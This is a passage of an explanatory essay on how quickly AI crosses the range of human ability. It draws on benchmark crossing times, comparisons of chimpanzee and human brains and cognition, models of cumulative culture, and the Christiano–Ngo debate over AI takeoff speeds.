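Margondai and colleagues conclude from cases like these that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same pattern on some recent tests. But these cases include only tasks on which AI has already reached expert level, so they leave out those where it is taking longer. Margondai and colleagues note that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. They also cite a comparison on AI research problems in which the best systems scored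 four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to avoid choosing tasks one by one. It used the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on a single scale, even if no model has taken every test. The lab added groups of people as if they were models.

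| Group | Estimated ability | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

If the forecast is right, AI will have taken about five years to go from matching the average person to matching the top performer on technical and scientific tests. On this scale, the top performer is as far above the expert as the expert is above the average person, which is closer to Hofstadter's picture of Einstein than to Yudkowsky's. But the evidence is slight, because most groups have only two to four scores, and the top performer's position is based on one mathematician's result and one geography game player's result.

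The lab also left out eight of the 38 tests, mainly ones that are easy for people and hard for models. With those tests included, the average human scored higher than the expert, because crowd workers had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones. A critic objected that AI clearly hasn't surpassed average humans or experts, since both still have jobs. The lab replied that its results concern closed questions under controlled conditions, and that a model that scores at an expert's level can't necessarily replace one.

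The lab's follow-up, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with four and finds that the dates when models reach human levels vary widely between them. Models have probably passed every human group on scientific knowledge. On long practical tasks, they were only reaching the level of the skilled generalist in August 2026. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, and would match the top performer in mid-2028 if the trend continues. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test and test-taker, so they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs models were still below the average person at puzzles. The analysis was done just before GPT-6 Astra came out.

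AI progress on ordinary work may not follow the same course as progress on tests. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* contrasts "crashing waves", in which a model goes from almost never doing a task to almost always doing it within a few years, with a "rising tide" of smoother gains. METR's work had suggested crashing waves. Across thousands of real work tasks, the MIT researchers found fast improvement that mostly resembled a rising tide.

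### Four explanations for a slow crossing

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander asked why machines had taken decades to progress from the level of a poor human player to that of an excellent one if human brains are so alike. He considered four explanations, which lead to different expectations about general-purpose models.

Katja Grace argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that harmful mutations make people vary in ability whether or not brains are easy to improve. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same but have very different top speeds. Some are slow because of a fault, such as a broken fuel tank, that takes an afternoon to fix. Someone building their first car from scratch might match the speed of the slowest rocket car and expect to be racing soon, but could need another two centuries, because the broken rocket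 car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one.

The argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't predict a slow crossing, so it is compatible with both the 49 years in chess and the less than two years on GPQA. Alexander complains that it also leaves the main puzzle unsolved, since the difference between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the difference between that person and Einstein. The later cases complicate the argument, because OpenAI found that o1's results improved steadily with more training or more time to think. If a weak model mainly needs more of these, it may be more like the faulty rocket car than Grace's home-made car is.

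Alexander's second explanation is that brains are poorly suited to tasks like chess, so most people use only a little of their mental power on them. If so, beginners should play almost as badly as possible, so a machine would enter the human range as soon as it could play at all, then take a long time to reach the top. Even untrained people are very good at tasks that brains evolved for, such as seeing, so a machine should spend a long time below the human range on those tasks and then cross it quickly. The case studies fit this pattern surprisingly well.

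| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to end of range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 21 |
| English draughts | About 4 | About 38 |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| ImageNet | Over 14 | 3 |

However, only one of these tasks is natural, and AI crossed the human range on it quickly partly because even the best humans are not very good at it. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which relies on sight and movement. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Language models pose the opposite problem for this explanation. Graduate chemistry and olympiad geometry are as unnatural as chess, so models should have crossed those ranges slowly too. Defenders could answer that models learn from text in which people have written down their methods, whereas early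 chess programmers had to work out how to program such knowledge.

Alexander also suggests that machines are rarely at a human level in every part of a task. They may be far better than people at some parts and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall in the human range. In his example, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. He finds it surprising that such averages fall in the human range so often. A reader, alexsloat, offered a plausible answer to a related puzzle, suggesting that we only hold contests between people and computers when both sides have a chance, and so don't hold them for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

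This explanation predicts that general-purpose models will cross the human range quickly on single skills, though at widely separated dates, and slowly on any job that needs several of them. Suppose a model passes the best humans at recalling facts in 2023 and at managing a long project in 2028. It could spend five years in the human range on a job that requires both, even if it took only one year to cross that range on each skill. The later cases support this explanation better than they support the others. The four-axis study finds such a spread of dates, and the result of the research comparison reverses when the time limit goes from two hours to 32.

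The remaining possibility is that the human range really is wide, with an ordinary person far from Einstein even on a scale that includes mice. Alexander infers that AI improving at a steady rate would then take a long time to cross that range in areas like common sense, scientific planning and political judgement, as it did in chess. The distance between expert and top performer on the lab's scale somewhat supports this. The crossings that took only one to two years seem to be evidence against it, but they could also mean that progress has sped up.

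### Width and speed

A crossing time depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI is moving. If progress is steady,

T = W / r

where T is the crossing time, W the width of the range and r the rate of progress. In chess, W is about 2,100 Elo points, from a beginner's 800 to Rybka's 2,902, and r averaged 43 points a year. If ten times the effort had made programs improve ten times as fast, they would have crossed in five years, and the best players would have been exactly as far above beginners as before.

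In chess, at least, programs took a long time to cross the human range and improved at much the same pace there as above it. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best program of 1984 a rating of 1,631, and AI Impacts gives the best of 2020 a rating of 3,558. Programs therefore gained about 31 points a year up to 1984, 58 a year from then to 2006, and 47 a year from then to 2020, after they had passed every human player.

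The rate of progress in language models has changed a good deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures clearly accelerated around 2024, when models like o1 appeared, though perhaps not in tasks where correct answers are hard to check. Answers on GPQA and in the contests are easy to check, and AI passed the human experts on GPQA during this acceleration, while the range of human ability stayed the same.

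Measuring the range in computation instead of years is one way to separate its width from the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that, among large models, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points each time developers use ten times as much computation in training. This trend leaves out o1, whose training computation Epoch AI couldn't estimate. Guessing scores about 45 points below the 69.7% that OpenAI's experts scored, so closing that gap by computation alone would take roughly 5,000 times as much (10 to the power of 45/12). Developers covered that range in less than two years partly because they also found better methods, and newer models do better than older ones with the same computation. The range is therefore better measured in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms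 that use it.

Even a factor of 5,000 doesn't show whether the range is narrow in Yudkowsky's sense, because GPQA can't measure how far people are from other animals. Most adults would score about 25%, the same as a chimpanzee or a mouse.

The rate could change again while AI is still within the human range. *METR Time Horizons* expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once the type of training behind the recent gains takes up a large share of computing budgets and has less room to grow. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicts faster progress because it includes AI's contribution to AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. If that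 happened, AI would get from ordinary to best-human ability quickly, as Bostrom expects, even if the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was as wide as Hofstadter thought.

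## What separates humans from chimpanzees

Biologists have compared the brains of humans and chimpanzees, and psychologists have given both species tasks that need no reading, such as finding hidden food. If Yudkowsky is right that even the village idiot is far more intelligent than a chimpanzee, these comparisons should reveal a large gap somewhere.

### Three times the neurons

An adult human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. To find out whether it also has an unusual design, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped invent a method of counting neurons, the cells that carry signals. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float evenly, then counts the nuclei in a small sample. The average human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*,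 that is about three times as many as a gorilla or an orangutan has. Among primates, the number of neurons rises in proportion to brain size, so a chimpanzee should have a little under 30 billion.

Larger primate brains have more neurons, but the neurons themselves are not much larger, and humans are ordinary primates in this respect. Rodent neurons get bigger as the brain does, and Herculano-Houzel has calculated that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, her group reports that the human brain has the weight expected for its number of neurons. It also has the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, to neurons elsewhere, and some other primates have a higher ratio. Of these measures, only the total number of neurons is exceptional, and the group suggests that our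 ancestors reached it by overcoming a limit on energy that other apes still face.

The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because *The elephant brain in numbers* gives the African elephant 257 billion, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. That leaves about six billion for the rest of the elephant's brain, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Neuron counts could therefore still explain intelligence if only those in the cortex are included. The cortex is heavily involved in planning and language, which supports using this measure, but it is uncomfortable to choose it after seeing that the total puts elephants first. The encephalization quotient became popular in much the same way, after other measures had put some animals ahead of humans.

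A larger brain may also have different proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann for the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that people use for planning. In these figures, the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 9% in marmosets, which are small monkeys. The share already rises from marmosets to chimpanzees, so some of the further rise in humans may be what happens to any primate brain as it grows. The figures may therefore fit the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

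These measures give little support to Yudkowsky's claim that human and chimpanzee brains are vastly different in design. Tripling the number of a standard part is a modest design change, unless the connections between the parts also differ in ways that counting can't detect.

### Ranking species by one ability

Anyone who ranks species on a scale from mouse to chimpanzee to human also assumes that one ability determines the order. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published a test of one candidate, self-control, on 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes the two tasks. In one, an animal found food in the same place several times, watched somebody move it, and then had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder to get food, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder, where it could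 see the food straight ahead. Species with larger brains did better. Absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to body size, and the size of a species' social groups predicted very little.

Some small animals tested since then do not fit this pattern. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, gave the cylinder task to great tits, which got the food correctly 80% of the time, almost as often as apes do. A great tit's brain has 0.1% of the volume of a chimpanzee's. Small birds pack their neurons more densely than primates, but nowhere near a thousand times more. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* reports good results from guppies, whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's study. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, discusses an experiment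 in which birds with larger brains tended to do better than other birds, yet the birds did as well as primates with far larger brains. Brain size may therefore predict performance on this task among close relatives but not among distant ones.

The task may be too easy to tell us much. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes stopping a movement, which is all the cylinder requires, from self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Chimpanzees and cleaner fish have both failed a harder test, in which an animal must choose the smaller of two pieces of food to receive the larger. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial" after decades of research. It mentions a comparison of 39 carnivore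 species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem, whereas in MacLean's study absolute size was the better predictor.

Researchers can also test animals on many abilities and look for a general factor, as psychologists do with people. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews these attempts. In mice, a single factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the differences in performance, close to the figure of about 40% in people. The results for chimpanzees conflict. One team found a general factor among 99 chimpanzees and estimated that about half of the variation in it was genetic. Another team gave much the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and found no general factor. It also found none among 105 young children, however, so its method may have been unsuited to finding one.

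The evidence for an order is better across species. One analysis that Burkart and colleagues cite combined nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings between species, with the great apes at the top. Another analysis used reports of how often 62 primate species invent things, use tools, deceive each other and so on, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. A third, which analysed 99 individual animals from seven species, found no such factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that noise in individual animals' scores hid it, and they accept that most studies of this kind have too few animals or too few tasks.

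Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that a general factor is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of any mind. A single factor would rank towns quite well by their numbers of libraries, pubs and dentists, because towns with more people tend to have more of all three. That factor would reflect population, not a separate quality of general amenity. In the same way, a factor that ranks primate species might reflect brain size, motivation or ease of handling in captivity. Even if it does reflect intelligence, these studies support only the order in which Yudkowsky places the animals, not the distance from chimpanzees to humans, because they left humans out.

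### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail rejected any ranking of nonhuman vertebrates by intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes his conclusion that, leaving humans aside, there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates". He thought that all nonhuman vertebrates learn mainly by associating events, and that when one species does worse than another on a test, the cause is something other than intelligence. A goldfish, for example, might see the signal badly, find the response awkward, or not be hungry enough to try. Humans differ, in his view, because only we have an inborn capacity for language.

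If Macphail was right, the mouse and the chimpanzee belong at the same point on the scale, and the only gap is between them and humans. Two of his critics called the idea an epitaph for their field. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, which introduces a collection of papers about the idea, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) found it more plausible than it had once seemed. Nearly all the contributors agreed that animal species don't differ in kind. Researchers have taught pigeons to tell real words from strings of letters, for example, which many would once have thought only a primate could learn. Most contributors thought that species differ in degree, for instance in how quickly they learn or how flexibly they use what they learn. In *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) argue from research on birds that intelligence varies between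 species and that some birds do more than form associations.

As with language models, a defender of Macphail can always blame a failure on another obstacle, so it is difficult to prove him wrong. But if a goldfish failed because it wasn't hungry, a hungrier goldfish should succeed. An experiment with only ten animals of each species will also often miss a real difference, so failing to find one is poor evidence that the species are equal.

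### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, the orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and the children in a German city. The tasks took three to five hours over several days. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a reward as the experimenter moved the cups that hid it. The other six were about other individuals, such as working out what somebody was trying to do.

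The study tested two ideas against each other. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, the children should have outperformed the apes on the social tasks at an age when they were still no better on the physical ones.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
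|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading intentions and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The totals fit the second idea well, but each depends heavily on one task. In a task with one trial per participant, 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children succeeded in using a stick to pull in a reward. Children did clearly better on the other three tasks about cause and effect. For instance, they correctly judged from a rattle which container held the reward 85% of the time, compared with 61% for chimpanzees. Without the stick task, the average score on the physical tasks would be about 73% for children and 67% for chimpanzees.

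Nearly half of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from learning by watching, which was tested with only three trials. Without it, their lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still larger than their lead on the physical tasks, but by much less. On one social task, pointing to show the experimenter where food was, the three species did equally well.

Lucky guesses also make the physical scores look more alike than the underlying knowledge is. Suppose children must choose between two cups and guess when they don't know the answer. A child who knows it 60% of the time will score 80%, and one who knows it 20% of the time will score 60%, so a 40-point difference in knowledge appears as a 20-point difference in scores. Participants could succeed by guessing in 90% of the physical tasks but in only a third of the social ones.

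The participants' ages also matter. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had many years of development ahead of them. A newborn would do worse than these chimpanzees on the physical tasks and an adult would do much better, so humans must match chimpanzees at some age. We can therefore learn little from the tie alone. The children's large lead in learning from others, several years before school, is more informative.

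### Ayumu and the numerals

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, beat university students at a memory task. Ayumu had learned the order of the numerals from one to nine. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen, white squares soon covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers underneath. According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% right when the numerals were visible for about two thirds of a second. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40% and Ayumu stayed near 80%.

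Many people concluded that young chimpanzees have better memories than humans. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) pointed out that the chimpanzees had practised the memory task over many sessions, while the students they were compared with hadn't practised at all. They trained two people to match the accuracy of Ayumu, one of the chimpanzees. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* reports that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two more people in 2010, and both did better than Ayumu. Matsuzawa has maintained that no human has matched Ayumu when the screen shows all nine numerals, so the dispute isn't quite over.

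The two sides differed in more than practice. Ayumu was the best of the young chimpanzees, while the nine students were not chosen for their memories. Ordinary people also know many ways to improve their scores once they start to practise. Collins cites a 2022 review by Dwight Read and colleagues that puts chimpanzees' working memory, meaning what they can keep in mind while using it, at about two items, which is the level of a child of four or five and below that of an adult. The reviewers also doubt whether the numeral task tests working memory, since a brief afterimage of the screen might be enough to pass.

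A chimpanzee can still beat some humans at a mental task. After seeing five numerals for a fifth of a second, the chimpanzee Ayumu recalls their positions better than an untrained student does.

### Whether the tests are fair to apes

Humans designed and gave these tests. In the study of apes and toddlers, the children watched an adult of their own species through a window, with a parent in the room, while the apes watched an adult of a different species, sometimes through wire mesh. An ape that fails to copy a human may be bad at copying, or it may pay less attention to humans than a child does. Assuming that it is bad at copying, without checking how children would do with an ape as a teacher, is a version of the error Buckner called anthropofabulation.

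Herrmann and colleagues expected this objection and gave some evidence against it. Earlier studies had used the same social tasks with both human and ape partners, and the choice of partner seemed to make no difference. The apes weren't too nervous to perform, either. They approached strange objects and people more readily than the children did, and the bolder apes did no better than the timid ones on the social tasks. The bolder apes did do better on the physical tasks, so nervousness may have lowered some scores there.

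Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which Herrmann and colleagues connect with dogs' long history of living among people. The comparison could also mean that the social tasks partly measure how much an animal cares about what humans are doing. Wild chimpanzees have to care about what other chimpanzees are doing, so social tests designed by humans may favor human toddlers.

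Apes do better at learning from others when they have more time and a teacher of their own species. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia for three months, and none worked out how to get a peanut out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups. Over the next three months, 14 others learned the trick, presumably by watching. Chimpanzees can therefore learn things from each other that they don't discover alone, but they seem to do so slowly and unreliably.

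Recent experiments have also found abilities that earlier tests missed. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported in 2025 that bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, pointed to hidden food more quickly and more often when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. That suggests they noticed what the partner didn't know. Later that year Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported that chimpanzees change their minds when the evidence warrants it. A chimpanzee that had chosen a box because it rattled would switch after seeing better evidence for another box, and would discount the rattle on learning that a stone had caused it. Both results narrow the gap somewhat, though they come from carefully simplified tasks, and human adults wouldn't need that simplification.

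### Three explanations

Psychologists disagree about what produces the remaining gap. Their main explanations predict different results on tests.

| Explanation | What humans have | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capacity | More memory and processing power of the same kind | Humans lead on every sort of task, by more as the task requires holding more information |
| A new kind of ability | Reasoning about relations between relations | Apes fail tasks that need it, however much they practise |
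| Cumulative culture | Skills for learning from others, and many generations of accumulated knowledge | Humans lead early in social learning, and later in whatever their society teaches |

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defended the first explanation in 2024, arguing that humans can take in, hold and process more information than other animals, and that this one change produces our advantages in language, mathematics and much else. This fits well with Herculano-Houzel's scaled-up brain. It also explains how a difference in degree can look like a difference in kind. Asking whether one pair of objects differs in the same way as another pair requires keeping four things in mind, so someone who can keep only two in mind can't even consider the question, although their brain works in the same way as the brain of someone who can. In 2020 Cantlon, Piantadosi and colleagues had found that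 monkeys could learn to arrange brackets so that one pair sits inside another. Many linguists had thought only humans could handle such nested patterns. The monkeys needed more exposure than people did, as the explanation predicts.

The toddlers' results fit the capacity explanation poorly, because greater capacity should have helped them with cups and sticks as well as with people. Its defenders can reply that a child of two and a half doesn't yet have an adult's capacity, and that following a reward under one of three cups requires very little capacity anyway. The reply is reasonable but makes the explanation harder to test. It would help to give apes and older children increasingly demanding versions of one task and see whether the gap between them widens.

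Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in "Darwin's mistake" (2008) that humans have a kind of ability that other animals lack. They accept that animals notice relations such as "same" and "larger" when they can see them, but deny that animals can reason about relations apart from how things look, for instance by seeing that a lock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener. The objects don't look alike, so the solver has to notice that each pair contains something closed and the thing that opens it. A chimpanzee called Sarah had apparently solved such puzzles around 1980, but Penn and his colleagues think she could have used simpler methods, such as choosing objects she had seen together.

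Part of the toddler study supports Penn and his colleagues. The children did better than the apes at inferring a hidden reward from a noise or from the shape of a cloth over it, and Herrmann and colleagues admit that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. But the chimpanzees who discounted the rattle are evidence against Penn's view, because they seem to have connected a noise with something that could have produced it. Penn and his colleagues could look for a simpler account of that result too, but each new account makes it less clear what an ape would have to do to refute them.

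The third explanation is that much of the difference comes from outside the individual brain. Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that children build powerful new ways of thinking by taking part in cooperative activities with others. On this view, a child who grew up alone would have few distinctively human skills. Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, which turns only one way, because each generation keeps what the last one learned and can improve on it.

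Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, collected cases in which clever people failed because they lacked the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people showed them how to make flour from a plant called nardoo. The explorers copied part of the method but apparently left out steps that made the plant safe to live on, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their brains were as large as those of the Yandruwandha, who lived there comfortably. Nobody could have worked out the proper method in a few weeks of hunger, and the Yandruwandha had learned it from their parents.

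Culture can't be the whole explanation either. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child. She copied much human behaviour, but after several years of effort she could say only about four words. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speech, and other chimpanzees have since learned far more signs than Viki learned words. But none has grown up to join in human culture as children do. Something in the human brain, whether greater capacity or a new ability, must allow children to learn what the people around them know. The first two explanations could therefore explain what makes the third possible.

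### Copying errors

It may not take much of a change in the brain to make cumulative culture possible. In 2012 Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland published a mathematical model of how accurately skills have to pass from one individual to another before culture can accumulate. The core of the argument needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose someone invents a skill and passes it to one pupil, who passes it to one pupil, and so on, and that each pupil copies it correctly with probability *p*. The inventor certainly has the skill, the first pupil has it with probability *p*, the second with probability *p*², and so on. The average number of people who have it before it dies out is

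1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

A skill that people copy correctly 90% of the time lasts 10 steps on average, and one they copy correctly 95% of the time lasts 20.

| Chance of copying correctly | Average number of steps | Chance of reaching the 50th pupil |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% |

The average time a skill survives depends on how often copying fails, so halving the failures doubles it. A tester might need hundreds of trials to distinguish a species that copies correctly 90% of the time from one that manages 95%. Yet the second species would be about 15 times as likely to still have the skill after it had passed through 50 pupils in a row, and a skill has to survive to be improved. Lewis and Laland's full model also includes inventing new skills, modifying them and combining two into one. They found that small gains in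 accuracy could start culture accumulating, and that inventiveness mattered much less.

The toddler study found a much bigger difference than five points. Children copied correctly 86% of the time and chimpanzees 10%, which would give chains of about 7 and 1.1. Those figures shouldn't be taken literally, because a few demonstrations by a stranger are very different from the years a young chimpanzee spends watching its mother crack nuts.

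Real skills also pass along more than one line, so a modest improvement in copying can give a skill that would certainly have died out a chance of lasting. If everyone who has a skill teaches two pupils, and each pupil learns it 45% of the time, then each teacher produces 0.9 new teachers on average and the skill is certain to die out eventually. If each pupil learns it 55% of the time, the average is 1.1, and the skill has about one chance in three of lasting indefinitely.

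However, the formula covers one skill at a time, and some skills are harder to copy than others. Building a boat, for example, is harder to copy than catching a fish. As a species got better at copying, it could keep the easiest skills first and the harder ones later, so its total knowledge might grow more smoothly than the table suggests. Group size also matters, because a large group is more likely to contain someone who learned the difficult part correctly.

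If this account is roughly right, what humans have built is a poor measure of how much better we think than chimpanzees. Henrich's example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. He argues that the population was too small to keep difficult skills alive. Some archaeologists dispute that and think the Tasmanians gave up fishing because they had better food. Either way, people with brains like ours ended up with a much simpler set of tools than their ancestors had.

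## What the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI

Some writers on AI risk take the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a warning that AI could also improve suddenly. The argument matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from limited to overwhelming capability.

### The argument from evolution

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the human example as the evidence people usually give for expecting sudden progress. In steps, the argument goes:

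1. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution.
2. Their brains are still much alike.
3. Their achievements differ enormously, since only humans have language, art and science, and humans dominate the planet.
4. So a small change in a mind can bring an enormous gain in what it achieves.
5. AI systems are like brains in this respect, so a small change to an AI system could do the same.

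The claims about ancestry and brains are fairly secure, since a human brain is roughly an ape's brain with three times as many neurons. The claim about achievements depends on when we compare the species. People with brains like ours lived in small bands with stone tools for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and a visitor then might have ranked them only somewhat above the other apes. Most of today's gap opened later, while the brain hardly changed. A defender of the argument can reply that 100,000 years is less than 2% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, so the gain was still sudden on an evolutionary timescale.

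The gap between chimpanzees and humans supports two arguments about AI, one based on size and the other on design. If tripling the size of the brain made the difference, a similar increase in the computation used to train a model might do so too, and companies can manage that within a year or so. The design argument is that a small change to how a mind works can greatly increase its abilities. Yudkowsky thinks that there are places in the range of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Forecasters can measure growth in computation, but they can't use the design argument to predict a date, because nobody knows which change would matter or who will find it.

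Culture poses a problem for both versions. If humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly by learning what earlier people knew, language models can't repeat the leap in the same way, because their training data has included a large share of humanity's writing from the start. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* concludes that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. In most species, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only their genes, which change very slowly. Humans overcame this obstacle by passing on what they learned. AI developers never faced it, because they can keep a copy of everything a model has learned.

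Today's models face a milder version of this problem, since they stop learning when their training ends. A method that let thousands of copies of a model learn as they work and pool what they learn might change what AI can do, much as cumulative culture changed what humans could do.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply in a 2018 blog post called "Takeoff speeds". He argued that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. Evolution therefore selected only weakly for these abilities, and may have missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three. When conditions changed and these abilities became more useful, our ancestors improved at them quickly.

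Christiano thinks evolution makes steady progress on whatever it is selecting for, while other traits can change very fast. Evolution can't look ahead to the skills that a species' distant descendants will need. It also acts mainly on individuals, who "barely benefit at all" from passing on what they know, although their group may benefit a great deal. But AI developers select for usefulness all along, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly, without a long period of useless machines followed by a sudden leap.

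Smooth progress could still be very fast. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

### Ngo's examination

The wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument* uses the name that the researcher Richard Ngo gave Christiano's reply in 2020. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives a 50% probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He also considers explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

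| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is of little use to a species without human-level thinking and social skills | 40% | A skill could suddenly become valuable once others are good enough |
| Evolution did not select for it directly | 45% | Christiano is right that the leap came from a change in selection |
| It is too complex for a species without those other skills | 15% | Important skills could arrive quickly once the skills they depend on exist |

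Ngo calls these numbers very rough. He gives a total of 55% to explanations that he thinks favour fast progress in AI. He supports the one he gives the most weight partly by arguing that a small gain in copying accuracy makes a skill last much longer. He doubts Christiano's explanation because chimpanzees and other animals already help one another in ways that leave the helper worse off. Such behaviour can start among relatives and spread, and language may have started in the same way. On the other hand, he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

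Even if evolution missed something simple, AI researchers may miss things too. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models. The field dismissed them for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

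A delay of this kind could make the eventual leap larger. Suppose researchers overlook a good idea for ten years while computers become a thousand times more powerful. If the idea mainly saves computation, it will have lost much of its value by then, but if it works better with more computation, it will produce a far bigger jump than if they had found it at once. Ngo suspects that AI has moved from the first situation towards the second. He also points out that developers choose a training task and hope the skills carry over, rather than designing a model's abilities directly, so they may be selecting for something other than usefulness, as evolution did.

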